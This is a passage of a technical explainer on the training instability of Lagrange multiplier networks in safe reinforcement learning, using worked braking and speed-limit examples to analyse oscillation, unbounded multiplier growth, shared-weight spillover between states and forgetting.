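# Training instability of Lagrange multiplier networks and ways to stabilize them

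## Lagrange multipliers and multiplier networks in safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or excess speed, within a limit. A common way to impose the limit is to add a penalty to the training objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the program exceeds the limit and falls when it is safely within it. Some algorithms use a neural network, called a multiplier network, to set a separate multiplier for each situation. These networks are hard to train. The multipliers, and the behaviour that depends on them, can oscillate throughout training, or the multipliers can grow without bound.

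### A car that must brake

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) works through a simple safe reinforcement learning problem in detail, in which a car is heading for a fixed obstacle. The state is the car's distance to the obstacle and its speed. Every tenth of a second, the policy (the rule, here a neural network, that picks an action in each state) sets the car's deceleration between 0 and 10 metres per second squared. The reward at each step is minus the square of the deceleration, so it is highest if the car never brakes. The only reason to brake is the constraint that the distance must not fall below zero.

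The value of a state, v(s), is the expected discounted sum of future rewards when the policy starts from s. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, and in this example each further step multiplies the weight by a discount factor of 0.99. The cost value, v_C(s), is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. Suppose the car incurs a cost of 1 at the step where it hits the obstacle, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 35 metres from the obstacle, covers 2 metres per step. If it never brakes, it crashes at the 18th step, and its cost value is 0.99^18, or about 0.83. If the policy stops the car in time, the cost value is 0.

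The designer chooses a threshold d for the cost value. The violation, g(s) = v_C(s) − d, is positive where the policy breaks the constraint and negative where there is slack. A threshold of zero rules out any future cost, as Yang and colleagues note, while a positive one allows some. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) wanted robots to take dangerous actions in at most 10% of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, they converted that limit into a threshold of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

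Outside toy problems, nobody can compute the cost value exactly, because that would take many runs of the current policy from every state. A second neural network, the cost critic, estimates it from recorded experience. Training moves the critic's estimate at each step towards the cost just incurred plus the discounted estimate for the next step. An algorithm therefore works with an estimate of the violation for a policy that keeps changing.

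### One multiplier for the average, or one for every state

The older formulation of safe reinforcement learning limits only the average cost value over the possible starting states. Suppose the car has 100 equally likely starting states and the threshold is 0.1. If the policy stops in time from 90 of them and crashes at the 18th step from the other ten, the average cost value is 0.083, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though one run in ten ends in a collision.

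A trained policy can meet a safety limit on average and still exceed it in many individual runs. Ma and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with a single multiplier, on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles. At the end of training, the car's average rate of dangerous actions was 9.8%, just inside the 10% limit, but the rate was over the limit in 47 of 100 test runs with the final policy.

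The algorithm in that test builds its penalty into the training objective. Write J for the average value over starting states and J_C for the average cost value. The policy is adjusted to minimise, and the multiplier λ to maximise,

−J + λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training alternates between the two. After each change to the policy, the multiplier moves in proportion to the average violation:

λ ← max{0, λ + α(J_C − d)},

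where α is a learning rate. This rule is dual ascent. It needs no hand-tuned penalty, since the weight keeps rising until the average cost comes down. But in the example of the 100 starting states the average violation is 0.083 − 0.1 = −0.017, so dual ascent lowers the penalty while ten of the states still lead to a crash.

A state-wise constraint closes that gap by requiring g(s) ≤ 0 at every state. Lagrange's method uses a separate multiplier for each constraint, so each state needs its own. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a single multiplier is inadequate because it applies the same penalty to states that need very different ones. They say the resulting policy is usually too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones.

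Distance and speed vary continuously, so even the car has infinitely many states, and no program can store a separate multiplier for each. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this as the reason for using a neural network that maps a state to its multiplier. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues had earlier trained such a network for a purpose other than safety. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), they used it to make robots move at a required speed with as little effort as possible. They assumed that neighbouring states need similar multipliers, so the network could supply sensible values for states it was not trained on.

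### The gradient rule for a multiplier network

With a multiplier λ(s) for each state, the natural objective would add up λ(s)g(s) over all feasible states. Ma and colleagues replaced the sum, which no algorithm can compute, with an average over states that the program can sample:

E[−v(s) + λ(s)g(s)].

Averaging multiplies each state's constraint g(s) ≤ 0 by the probability of that state. Where that probability is positive, the same policies satisfy the constraint, and only the scale of the multipliers changes. States with probability zero drop out, so the constraint applies only to states where runs can start.

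If every state had its own stored number, dual ascent would carry over directly: λ(s) would rise by α times g(s). In the car example the multipliers of the ten dangerous states, where the violation is 0.73, would climb. Those of the other 90, where it is −0.1, would fall or stay at zero. A network has no such separate numbers, only weights w that determine its output everywhere. Feasible Actor-Critic therefore moves the weights along the gradient of the objective,

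w ← w + α g(s)∇λ(s),

averaged over a batch of sampled states. Here ∇λ(s) is the list of rates at which the output at s responds to each weight. A positive violation moves the weights so that the output at s goes up, and slack moves them so that it goes down. Two differences from the stored-number version matter later. The same weights also produce the outputs at other states, so a step taken for one state alters its neighbours. And the floor at zero has disappeared from the formula, so the designer has to enforce it through the network's output.

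### What a correct multiplier looks like

Dual ascent on stored numbers comes to rest at a state in only two ways. Either the violation is zero, or there is slack and the multiplier already sits at zero and can go no lower. Together with the constraint itself this gives the condition known as complementary slackness. At a solution, every state has g(s) ≤ 0, λ(s) ≥ 0, and λ(s)g(s) = 0. Slack goes with a zero multiplier, and a positive multiplier goes with a cost value exactly at the threshold. (Both can be zero at once in a borderline case.)

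When the car is still well short of the obstacle, the cost value is 0, so the constraint has slack and the correct multiplier is 0. When the car is approaching at speed, the reward favours coasting, so the penalty has to be large enough to offset it. The policies in these algorithms act partly at random, so the cost value varies continuously, and the best policy uses its whole allowance of 0.1 because any unused part could permit gentler braking. This balance determines the correct multiplier, which is roughly the strength of the reward's influence on the policy divided by the strength of the cost's influence. The argument assumes strong duality, meaning that the constrained problem and its multiplier version have the same solution. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail in complex environments.

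Some states do not fit this pattern because they are infeasible, meaning no policy can satisfy the constraint from there. For example, a car at 20 metres per second needs about 20 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 15 metres ahead, full braking only delays the crash from the eighth step to the tenth, and the cost value stays above 0.9 under every policy. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use the same braking problem and stress the difference between a state that is safe now and one from which the system can remain safe.

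In an infeasible state, the constraint violation is positive at every update, so dual ascent raises the multiplier indefinitely. Dual ascent also raises the multiplier in a feasible state while the current policy violates the constraint. The updates therefore differ between the two cases only once the policy improves enough to satisfy the constraint in the feasible state.

Ma and colleagues used this behaviour to judge whether a state is feasible. They took a zero multiplier as a sign that the state is comfortably safe, a moderate one as a sign that it is on the edge of feasibility, and a very large one as a sign that it is infeasible. In their obstacle tasks they set the threshold for infeasibility at 2, an estimate based on the ratio of the two gradients. In one recorded run the multiplier exceeded 2 while a moving block obstructed the robot, which turned and waited, and the multiplier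 dropped once the block had gone. They showed one run for each of two tasks, which illustrates the idea more than it tests it. This use of the multiplier explains why people care about the accuracy of a multiplier network as well as the safety of the final policy.

### The networks in the training loop

Four kinds of network train at the same time.

| Network | Input | Output | Direction of training |
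|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | State | Probabilities over actions | Lower −v(s) + λ(s)g(s) |
| Reward critics | State and action | Estimated future reward | Match the reward received plus the discounted next estimate |
| Cost critic | State and action | Estimated future cost | Match the cost incurred plus the discounted next estimate |
| Multiplier network | State | λ(s) | Raise λ(s)g(s) |

Feasible Actor-Critic has two reward critics and one cost critic. Zhang and colleagues use two of each, and take the lower reward estimate and the higher cost estimate so that errors tend to be on the cautious side. Both algorithms compute the "next estimate" in the table from slowly changing copies of their critics. Bohez and colleagues use a single network that outputs both value estimates and the multiplier.

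At every update, all the networks train on a random batch from a replay buffer, a large store of past steps, each recorded as a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state. Reusing old experience greatly reduces the amount of simulation needed, but it changes which states the multiplier network learns from. The objective averages over starting states, whereas the buffer holds states visited by both recent and older policies, and this mixture changes as the policy does.

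The networks also form a loop. A new multiplier changes the policy's objective and so its behaviour, the cost critic adjusts to the new behaviour after a delay, and the critic's estimate determines the next change in the multiplier. The relative speed of these updates, or their timescales, therefore matters a good deal. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets separate learning rates for the critics, the policy and the multiplier, and Feasible Actor-Critic also updates the multiplier network less often than the policy.

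### Three forms of instability

Instability here covers three kinds of failure, which can occur together or separately. The most visible is oscillation of cost and return during training. The policy breaks the constraint, the multiplier grows, the policy becomes overcautious and gives up reward, the multiplier shrinks, and the violations return. Training with a single multiplier can oscillate in the same way. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain in control engineering terms that dual ascent adds up past violations, so the penalty stays high for a while after the violations stop. Ma and colleagues list oscillation among the unsolved problems of their own algorithm.

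A multiplier can also grow without limit, especially in infeasible states. Bohez and colleagues point out that a very large multiplier inflates the policy's whole objective, and that methods that train an explicit policy network are particularly sensitive to large values and to swings in them.

The remaining failure is a multiplier that is high in safe states, where complementary slackness requires it to be zero. Training curves may not reveal this, since the policy can look safe while earning less reward than it could. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the network's tendency to extend a penalty from a hazard to the safe states around it. They also describe the reverse error, in which the states in the training batches shift and the network loses penalties still needed elsewhere.

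A multiplier network is not always worse than a single multiplier. When Bohez and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to maintain a speed of at least half a metre per second, a single multiplier produced large swings between too slow and too fast, while a state-dependent multiplier followed the target more closely. However, they kept the multiplier within fixed limits, which the original Feasible Actor-Critic rule lacks.

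Evidence about what causes these failures and what prevents them comes from several sources. Calculations for one or two states show a mechanism exactly, but only in very small problems. Convergence theorems cover whole algorithms, but under assumptions that neural networks seldom meet. Published settings show which combinations worked but not which components mattered, a question that a few controlled experiments address. There is more research on single multipliers and on constrained learning in other fields, but only part of it applies to multiplier networks.

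## Calculations for one state: oscillation and unbounded growth

Even with one state and no neural network, dual ascent can make a stored multiplier oscillate or grow without bound. Zhang and colleagues write that a multiplier network amplifies the oscillations that such methods already have. For one state, a short calculation gives the size and timing of those oscillations.

### One speed and one limit

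Suppose a robot chooses a speed x. It earns the most reward at a speed of 2, but the limit is 1. The problem is to

minimise ½(x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1.

The violation is x − 1, so the training objective is ½(x − 2)² + λ(x − 1). Its slope in x is x − 2 + λ. At the best permitted speed, x = 1, the slope is zero only if λ = 1, so the correct multiplier is 1.

Training does not know this and has to find it step by step. Gradient descent changes x at rate η_x, and dual ascent changes λ at rate η_λ:

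x ← x − η_x(x − 2 + λ)
λ ← λ + η_λ(x − 1)

Write u = x − 1 for the violation and m = λ − 1 for the error in the multiplier. If the steps are small, u and m change almost continuously, at the rates

u′ = −η_x(u + m) and m′ = η_λ u.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second removes m:

u″ + η_x u′ + η_x η_λ u = 0.

Trying a solution of the form e^(st) gives the characteristic equation

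s² + η_x s + η_x η_λ = 0, with roots s = ½(−η_x ± √(η_x² − 4η_x η_λ)).

If η_λ is below η_x/4, both roots are negative real numbers and the violation decays smoothly. Above η_x/4, the roots are complex and the violation oscillates as it decays. The same equation describes a weight on a spring with friction η_x and stiffness η_x η_λ, so raising η_λ increases the stiffness but not the friction.

The table follows a run that starts at x = 2 and λ = 0, with η_x = 0.01. The figures are approximate.

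| Multiplier rate η_λ | Updates until the violation is below 0.1 | Highest λ | Lowest x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,160 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0025 (= η_x/4) | 780 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 210 | 1.30 | 0.84 |
| 0.04 | 86 | 2.25 | 0.56 |

The slowest multiplier never overshoots, but the robot exceeds the speed limit for about 25 times as long as it does with the fastest. The fastest multiplier then slows the robot to about half the permitted speed.

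The value η_x/4 is specific to this problem. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) gives the roots for any problem with one variable, a quadratic objective and a linear constraint. If the objective has curvature h and the constraint has slope a, the paper's formula gives η_λ = η_x h²/(4a²) as the threshold for oscillation. Multiplying the cost by ten therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of 100. In safe reinforcement learning, h and a are unknown and differ from state to state, so the same pair of learning rates can cause slow convergence in some states and oscillation in others.

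### Why the multiplier peaks late

In the run with η_λ = 0.01, λ overshoots because the policy takes time to respond. λ reaches its correct value of 1 after about 121 updates, but the speed is still 1.55, so the violation keeps adding to λ. At update 242 the speed has fallen to the limit and λ has risen to 1.30. λ then begins to fall, but it is still above 1, so it keeps pushing the speed down, to 0.84 at update 363. λ returns to 1 only around update 484, after the robot has driven too slowly for 240 updates.

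The multiplier sums past violations, so it rises as long as there is any violation and peaks when the violation ends. The constraint must then be slack for long enough to bring the multiplier back down.

The lag also appears in full-scale training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* plots the cost and the single multiplier while a simulated four-legged robot is trained, and the multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as typical of a badly tuned controller that responds only to accumulated error, so they added terms that respond to the current error and its trend.

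One result from Stooke and colleagues seems to contradict the table. In another four-legged robot task, raising the multiplier's learning rate made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they vanished. The starting point probably explains the difference. The table starts with a large violation. If the robot instead starts at the limit with a multiplier of 0, its speed peaks at 1.55 with η_λ = 0.01, 1.36 with 0.04 and 1.09 with 1. The multiplier overshoots more as η_λ increases, with peaks of 1.16, 1.44 and 1.85. The robot tasks are closer to this second case, because cost tends to build up as the policy learns to earn reward. Stooke and colleagues also found that with a fast multiplier, the penalty jumped between its extremes early in training and the robots ended up earning less reward.

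In *Constrained Differential Optimization*, Platt and Barr (1988) derived the spring equation for a general problem and proved that the motion settles if the friction is positive in every direction and the variables stay bounded. They noted that as the constraint's strength increases, damped oscillation sets in, then becomes faster and takes longer to settle. In the one-state problem, the swings shrink at the rate η_x/2 whatever the multiplier's speed, but a fast multiplier still takes longer to settle because its first swing is larger.

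### No friction

The friction in the spring equation comes from the curvature of the reward. Suppose the robot simply earns more the faster it goes, so that the problem is to minimise −x subject to x ≤ 1. The correct multiplier is again 1, but now

u′ = −η_x m and m′ = η_λ u,

and the characteristic equation loses its middle term:

s² + η_x η_λ = 0.

Its roots are purely imaginary, so the speed and the multiplier circle the solution forever. The learning rates set the frequency of this oscillation but cannot remove it.

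Real training takes separate steps, which makes the oscillation grow. If each update computes both changes from the old values, multiplying out shows that η_λ u² + η_x m² grows by a factor of exactly 1 + η_x η_λ every time. With both rates at 0.1, the distance from the solution doubles about every 140 updates, or a little over two cycles. The spiral stops widening when λ hits its floor of zero. The speed then climbs back to the limit while λ stays at zero, and the next cycle starts from the same place as the last, with the speed reaching about 2.1 each time.

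If the policy's step uses the multiplier that has just been updated, the swings here neither grow nor shrink, as long as the steps are small. Sohrabi and colleagues prefer these alternating updates because earlier work proved that they differ from simultaneous updates in this way on problems without curvature. Curvature also limits the growth, so in the original problem, whose reward is curved, simultaneous updates spiral outward only if η_λ exceeds 1, far above the value at which oscillation begins.

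Platt and Barr encountered the frictionless case when recovering a grid of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each row and column, from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, and their method oscillated without damping until they added a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation.

Curvature can also be negative. If the robot's reward is ½x², which rises more steeply as speed increases, the best speed near the limit and the correct multiplier are both still 1. But the friction term changes sign, to −η_x s, and the motion spirals outward even with infinitely small steps. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) lists this among the limits of Lagrangian training for neural networks, whose objectives can have negative curvature in some directions even at a correct solution.

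### Growth in an infeasible state

The examples so far have always had a permitted speed. If the original reward is kept but the violation becomes 2 + ½x², no speed is permitted, because the violation is always at least 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, every update raises λ by at least 0.02, so λ passes 200 within 10,000 updates and keeps growing in proportion to the length of training.

The best speed for a multiplier λ is 2/(1 + λ), which is 2 with no penalty and about 0.01 at λ = 200. Removing the reward at λ = 200 would only lower the speed from about 0.01 to 0, so the reward has practically no influence on the policy in this state.

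That outcome can be desirable. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the policy is meant to reduce the violation as far as it can in an infeasible state and ignore the reward. However, as the growing multiplier makes the reward negligible, it also enlarges the policy's steps until the policy becomes unstable. Each gradient step on x multiplies its distance from the best speed by 1 − η_x(1 + λ). With η_x = 0.01 and λ = 200, that factor is −1.01, so each step overshoots to the other side and lands slightly further away. Stooke and colleagues met the same problem with a single multiplier and divided the policy's objective by 1 + λ, which would keep the steps in this example at their original size.

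Contradictory constraints have the same effect, as in Platt and Barr's example of requiring x = 0 and x = 1 at once. Their method settles on a compromise while the two multipliers diverge to plus and minus infinity. They suggested limiting the multipliers to some large value.

### Corollary 6 and its assumptions

Ma and colleagues state in Corollary 6 of *Feasible Actor-Critic* that dual ascent drives the multiplier of an infeasible state to infinity. They therefore treat a very large multiplier as a sign of infeasibility. Their proof uses only the multiplier's gradient, which is positive at every update because no policy brings the cost value down to the threshold.

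This is nearly right for a multiplier stored as a number, but a positive gradient alone is not enough. If the violation halved at every update, the multiplier would converge to a finite value. The argument requires the violation to be at least some fixed δ > 0 under every policy. Then λ is at least αδn after n updates at learning rate α, which goes to infinity. The braking car meets this condition because its violation is never below 0.8 with an obstacle 15 metres ahead, so a learning rate of 0.01 takes the multiplier to at least 80 in 10,000 updates. If the learning rate shrinks, its sum over all updates must still be infinite.

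The proof also depends on assumptions about the training loop. The multiplier responds to the critic's estimate of the cost value, so it falls if the critic wrongly puts an infeasible state below the threshold. The state, or one very like it, has to keep appearing in the training batches. The gradient in the proof is taken with respect to the network's weights, so it is a vector with no single sign. The proof treats the output at each state as if it could change independently, which is true of a table of multipliers but not of a network.

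The corollary also holds in only one direction, since infeasible states end up with large multipliers but feasible states can have them too. In the speed-limit problem, the ratio of the reward and cost gradients, on which Ma and colleagues based their dividing line, is 1 at the solution, yet λ reached 2.25 in the run with the fastest multiplier. Anyone judging feasibility from λ at that moment would have wrongly concluded that the state was infeasible.

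### The effect of Adam

These calculations use plain gradient ascent, in which doubling the violation doubles the change in the multiplier. But most neural networks are trained with an optimizer that rescales the gradients. Ma and colleagues used Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate.

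For a stored multiplier, the gradient is the violation. If the violation is constant, the division cancels it, and λ rises by the learning rate at every update. The table shows λ after 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Constant violation | Plain gradient ascent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 90 | 9,000 | 100 |

The threshold in Ma and colleagues' obstacle tasks is 10, so a robot would have a violation of 90 if every step were dangerous. Under Adam, the multiplier still grows linearly and without bound, but the speed of growth no longer depends on how badly the policy breaks the constraint. The multiplier's value therefore depends more on how long a violation has lasted than on how large it was. Noise slows the growth. If the standard deviation of the violation estimates equals their mean, the step is about 70% of the learning rate.

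Adam also lengthens the lag. Suppose the violation has been 2 for thousands of updates and then turns into slack of 0.1. With Ma and colleagues' decay rates of 0.9 for the average gradient and 0.999 for the average squared gradient, the average gradient stays positive for another 28 updates, so λ keeps rising. After that λ falls slowly, because the average squared gradient still reflects the earlier violation. The downward steps start at half the size that plain gradient ascent would take and remain smaller for roughly 1,400 updates.

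Sohrabi and colleagues tested Adam on a small classification problem with 70 constraints, each with its own stored multiplier. Although they tuned the learning rate separately for each method, Adam's multipliers oscillated, and neither Adam nor plain gradient ascent reached the correct multiplier values. Every run that did not diverge still classified the training data perfectly, so training accuracy did not reveal that the multipliers were wrong.

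When a network outputs the multiplier, Adam's learning rate applies to each weight, not to the multiplier. Ma and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.00005. A stored multiplier rising by that amount per update would need 40,000 updates to get from 0 to their infeasibility threshold of 2. But their network's output is a weighted sum of 256 hidden units. If each unit outputs 1 and all the weights in that sum rise together, the multiplier gains about 0.013 per update and crosses the threshold after roughly 160 updates.

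## Calculations for shared weights: how updates spread between states

A multiplier network produces all its outputs from the same weights, so an update for one state also changes the multipliers of others. A short calculation gives the size and direction of these changes. It also accounts for the excessive penalties on safe states and the lost penalties on dangerous ones that Zhang and colleagues describe.

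### The change at one state

One update of the network adds α E_s[g(s)∇λ(s)] to the weights w, where E_s is the average over the sampled states s. If the step is small, the output at any state x changes by the inner product of ∇λ(x) with the change in the weights:

Δλ(x) ≈ ∇λ(x)·Δw = α E_s[g(s) k(s,x)], where k(s,x) = ∇λ(s)·∇λ(x).

The function k, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much an update made for s also changes the output at x. The formula is exact if the output is a weighted sum of fixed features. For other networks, it leaves out terms of order α², and k itself changes as the weights change.

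Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived the same expression for critics, with the critic's prediction error in place of the violation. With finitely many states, the multiplier update is the matrix product Δλ = αKDg, where K is the matrix of kernel values, D is the diagonal matrix of sampling probabilities and g is the vector of violations.

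When the multipliers are stored in a table, each state has its own weight, so k(s,x) is 1 if s and x are the same state and 0 otherwise. The formula then reduces to Δλ(x) = α p(x)g(x), where p(x) is the probability of sampling x. With a single multiplier, k is 1 for every pair of states, so every state's penalty changes by α times the average violation. A multiplier network falls between these extremes.

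The spread matters a great deal in practice because each batch contains only a small fraction of the stored states. Ma and colleagues drew batches of 256 steps from a buffer of up to 500,000. With a full buffer, a given step enters a batch about once in 2,000 multiplier updates. In the other updates, its multiplier changes only because of the states that are in the batch.

Other networks in reinforcement learning show the same effect, which Tang and Berseth (2024) call churn in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*. They cite an earlier finding that one ordinary update of a critic changes the preferred action in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer. They also show that critic churn and policy churn can reinforce each other. A multiplier network adds a third source of churn to the same loop.

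An update's side effects on other states can also cancel out. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) tracks a critic's estimate for one state and action. It moved by an average of 0.07 or −0.10, depending on the error, when the pair was in the batch, and by −0.0003 when it was not. Prediction errors have mixed signs, so their side effects tend to average out, but violations near a hazard are mostly positive, so theirs add up.

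### An infeasible state beside a safe one

Suppose the multiplier is a weighted sum of two features, λ(s) = w·φ(s), so that ∇λ(s) is simply the feature vector φ(s). State A is infeasible, with features (1, 0) and a violation of +2. State B is safe, with features (0.8, 0.6) and a violation of −1. Each makes up half of the sampled states. Then k(A,A) = k(B,B) = 1 and k(A,B) = 0.8, and one update gives

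Δλ(A) = α(½·2·1 − ½·1·0.8) = 0.6α
Δλ(B) = α(½·2·0.8 − ½·1·1) = 0.3α.

B has slack, yet its multiplier rises. The table compares this with the two extremes.

| Storage of the multipliers | Change in λ(A) | Change in λ(B) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate number for each state | +1.0α | −0.5α, down to the floor of 0 |
| Shared weights, k(A,B) = 0.8 | +0.6α | +0.3α |
| One multiplier for both | +0.5α | +0.5α |

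If the violations stay the same, 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 raise λ(A) from 0 to 60 and λ(B) from 0 to 30. Within 700 updates, both exceed 2, the value above which Ma and colleagues classed a state as infeasible, even though the correct multiplier for B is 0.

The two features can represent the correct multipliers, since weights (60, −80) give 60 at A and 0 at B. But each update moves the weights by α(0.6, −0.3), and along that direction the multiplier at B is always half the multiplier at A. A larger network would therefore not necessarily solve the problem, because the direction of the step causes it.

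The outcome also depends on how often each state appears in the batches.

| Share of A among sampled states | λ(A) | λ(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 29% | falls | falls |
| 29% to 38% | rises | falls |
| Above 38% | rises | rises |

Both multipliers move in the right direction only in the middle row. The top row contradicts Corollary 6 of *Feasible Actor-Critic*, which says that the multiplier of an infeasible state goes to infinity. If A makes up 10% of the samples, its multiplier changes by α(0.2 − 0.72) = −0.52α per update, even though A violates the constraint every time. This happens because the shared weights carry over the slack at B, which outweighs the violation at A.

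Ma and colleagues found that some states still violated the constraint at the end of training, and attributed this to infeasible states in the batch.

### Violations can be much larger than slack

In the example, the violation at A is twice the slack at B. The imbalance can be far greater because costs cannot be negative, so the slack cannot exceed the threshold. If each step costs 0 or 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the cost value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With Ma and colleagues' threshold of 10, the violation can therefore reach 90, while the slack cannot exceed 10. Zhang and colleagues use the same discount factor and a default threshold of 0.1, so the violation can in principle reach 99.9, while the slack cannot exceed 0.1.

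A policy that grows more cautious at B can add slack there, which pushes λ(B) back down. The slack can't exceed the threshold, because the cost value can't fall below 0. In the example, λ(B) stops rising once the slack reaches 1.6, which is possible with a threshold of 10 but not with 0.1.

The next table shows how often B would have to appear in the batches, relative to A, to keep B's multiplier from rising. Here B has the greatest possible slack, and k(A,B) is still 0.8.

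| Threshold | Violation at A | Greatest slack at B | Samples of B needed per sample of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 799 |

Other safe states near B would help, because their slack also spreads to B. But a strict threshold leaves little slack, so a few bad states can raise the penalty over a large safe area. Lowering the threshold to make the policy safer makes this more likely.

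The error reduces reward because, with λ(B) at 30, the policy would give up to 30 units of reward at B to lower an already acceptable cost value by one.

### Fast and slow parts of an update

Shared weights also affect the oscillations of feasible states. The violations in the two-state example, +2 and −1, are the sum of a part common to both states, +0.5 each, and a part that differs between them, +1.5 at A and −1.5 at B. The matrix KD multiplies the common part by 0.9 and the differing part by 0.1, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6 at A and 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.3 at B, as before. For parts of equal size, the network therefore changes the overall level of the penalty nine times as fast as it changes the difference between the two states' penalties.

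Now suppose that both states are feasible and that each is an instance of the speed-limit problem, in which the violation oscillates if the multiplier's learning rate exceeds a quarter of the policy's. Suppose also that the policy sets the speed in each state independently and that both learning rates are 0.01. The common part of the error then oscillates, because it behaves as if the multiplier's rate were 0.009, well above the limit of 0.0025. The differing part behaves as if the rate were 0.001, at which the violation took about 2,160 updates to die away.

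Lowering the learning rate to stabilize the common part would make the differing part even slower. The difference in speed grows as more states share weights. With 100 equally likely states and a kernel value of 0.8 between each pair, the common part moves about 400 times as fast as any difference between states.

This makes precise one of Zhang and colleagues' explanations, that an overshoot at one state spreads to neighbouring states and amplifies the policy's swings. Multipliers at states with overlapping gradients tend to rise and fall together. A multiplier network can then oscillate much as a single multiplier does, while the differences between states, which are the reason for using a network, emerge slowly.

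### Rare states

Because of the factor p(s) in the average, a rarely sampled state has little influence on the weights, even when its violation is large. Yet the correct multiplier for such a state may need to be large. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies supervised learning in which a model must satisfy a constraint on every data point. It shows that a point's multiplier measures how strongly its constraint affects the best achievable objective, divided by the probability of sampling that point. Large multipliers therefore belong to points that are rarely sampled and whose constraints strongly affect the objective.

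Applied to a table of multipliers, their result implies that a point that becomes ten times rarer but affects the objective as much as before needs a multiplier ten times larger. Dual ascent also raises that multiplier ten times more slowly, so it takes a hundred times as many updates. A network can reduce this number if the point's neighbours also violate the constraint, because their updates raise its multiplier too. If the neighbours have slack, their updates push its multiplier down.

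A replay buffer makes the sampling uneven, and the imbalance changes during training. Early in a run the policy crashes often, so the buffer fills with dangerous states. Later the buffer holds mostly safe ones. In the two-state example, this moves training from the bottom row of the sampling table to the top row, so B is penalised too much at first and A too little later.

### Forgetting when the policy moves

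Once the policy avoids A altogether, new experience no longer includes it, and old experience eventually drops out of the buffer. Zhang and colleagues use a buffer of two million steps in runs of four million, so by the end of a run it holds only experience from the second half.

Once the batches contain only B, each update changes λ(B) by −α and λ(A) by −0.8α. If λ(A) is 60, λ(B) is 30 and α is 0.01, λ(B) reaches zero after 3,000 updates, and λ(A) falls to 36 even though nothing about A has changed. A table with a separate multiplier for each state would have kept λ(A) at 60. If the policy drifted back to A, the penalty there would be weaker. New violations would then raise the multiplier again, which can start another cycle.

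A strict threshold slows this kind of forgetting. With a slack of 0.1, the same decline takes 30,000 updates, because a small slack reduces the penalty at A more slowly, though it is also too weak to hold down the penalty at B. Adam removes much of this protection, because it makes a long run of small slacks move the weights about as fast as a run of large ones.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described the problem for deep Q-networks, which choose actions by comparing a critic's estimates. Lipton and colleagues point out that an agent with a table never forgets what it has learned about its environment, whereas a network can. They also argue that a larger buffer would not be enough, because even if training samples evenly from all past experience, states that the policy no longer visits become a vanishing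 share of it. Their agents kept returning to catastrophic states on simple problems, including one with a single continuous state variable and two actions.

Other agents have shown related behaviour. In *Trial without Error* (2017), the probability that an agent would take a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3 after it had mastered the video game Pong, which the researchers attributed to forgetting. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), a study of simulated driving and control, reports periodic crashes even after hundreds of millions of training steps. Both results show that safety behaviour can fade during training, but they concern networks that choose actions or estimate values, so they do not measure the loss of a learned multiplier.

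Replaying dangerous states as a remedy has had mixed results. Lipton and colleagues trained a separate network on equal numbers of stored dangerous and safe states to predict whether a catastrophe was near. They used its output as a penalty, and their agents learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely on the toy problems. The 2018 study restarted some episodes from states that had led to a crash, which made the agent more cautious but did not improve its average reward.

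For a multiplier network trained by dual ascent, sampling evenly would bring back the original two-state example, in which A makes up half of the batch and the penalty on B keeps rising. Lipton and colleagues' network avoids this because it learns fixed labels, 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe, and its updates shrink as its predictions approach them. But the violation at an infeasible state never shrinks to zero.

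### Weight-space ascent and dual ascent

Zhang and colleagues claim that gradient ascent on the weights of a multiplier network is not dual ascent on the multiplier function, because the network's nonlinearity distorts the step. Dual ascent on the function would change the multiplier at each state by αg(s), or by αp(s)g(s) if the objective is an average over states. The calculation above shows that the network's multipliers change by αKDg, so Zhang and colleagues are right that the two updates differ.

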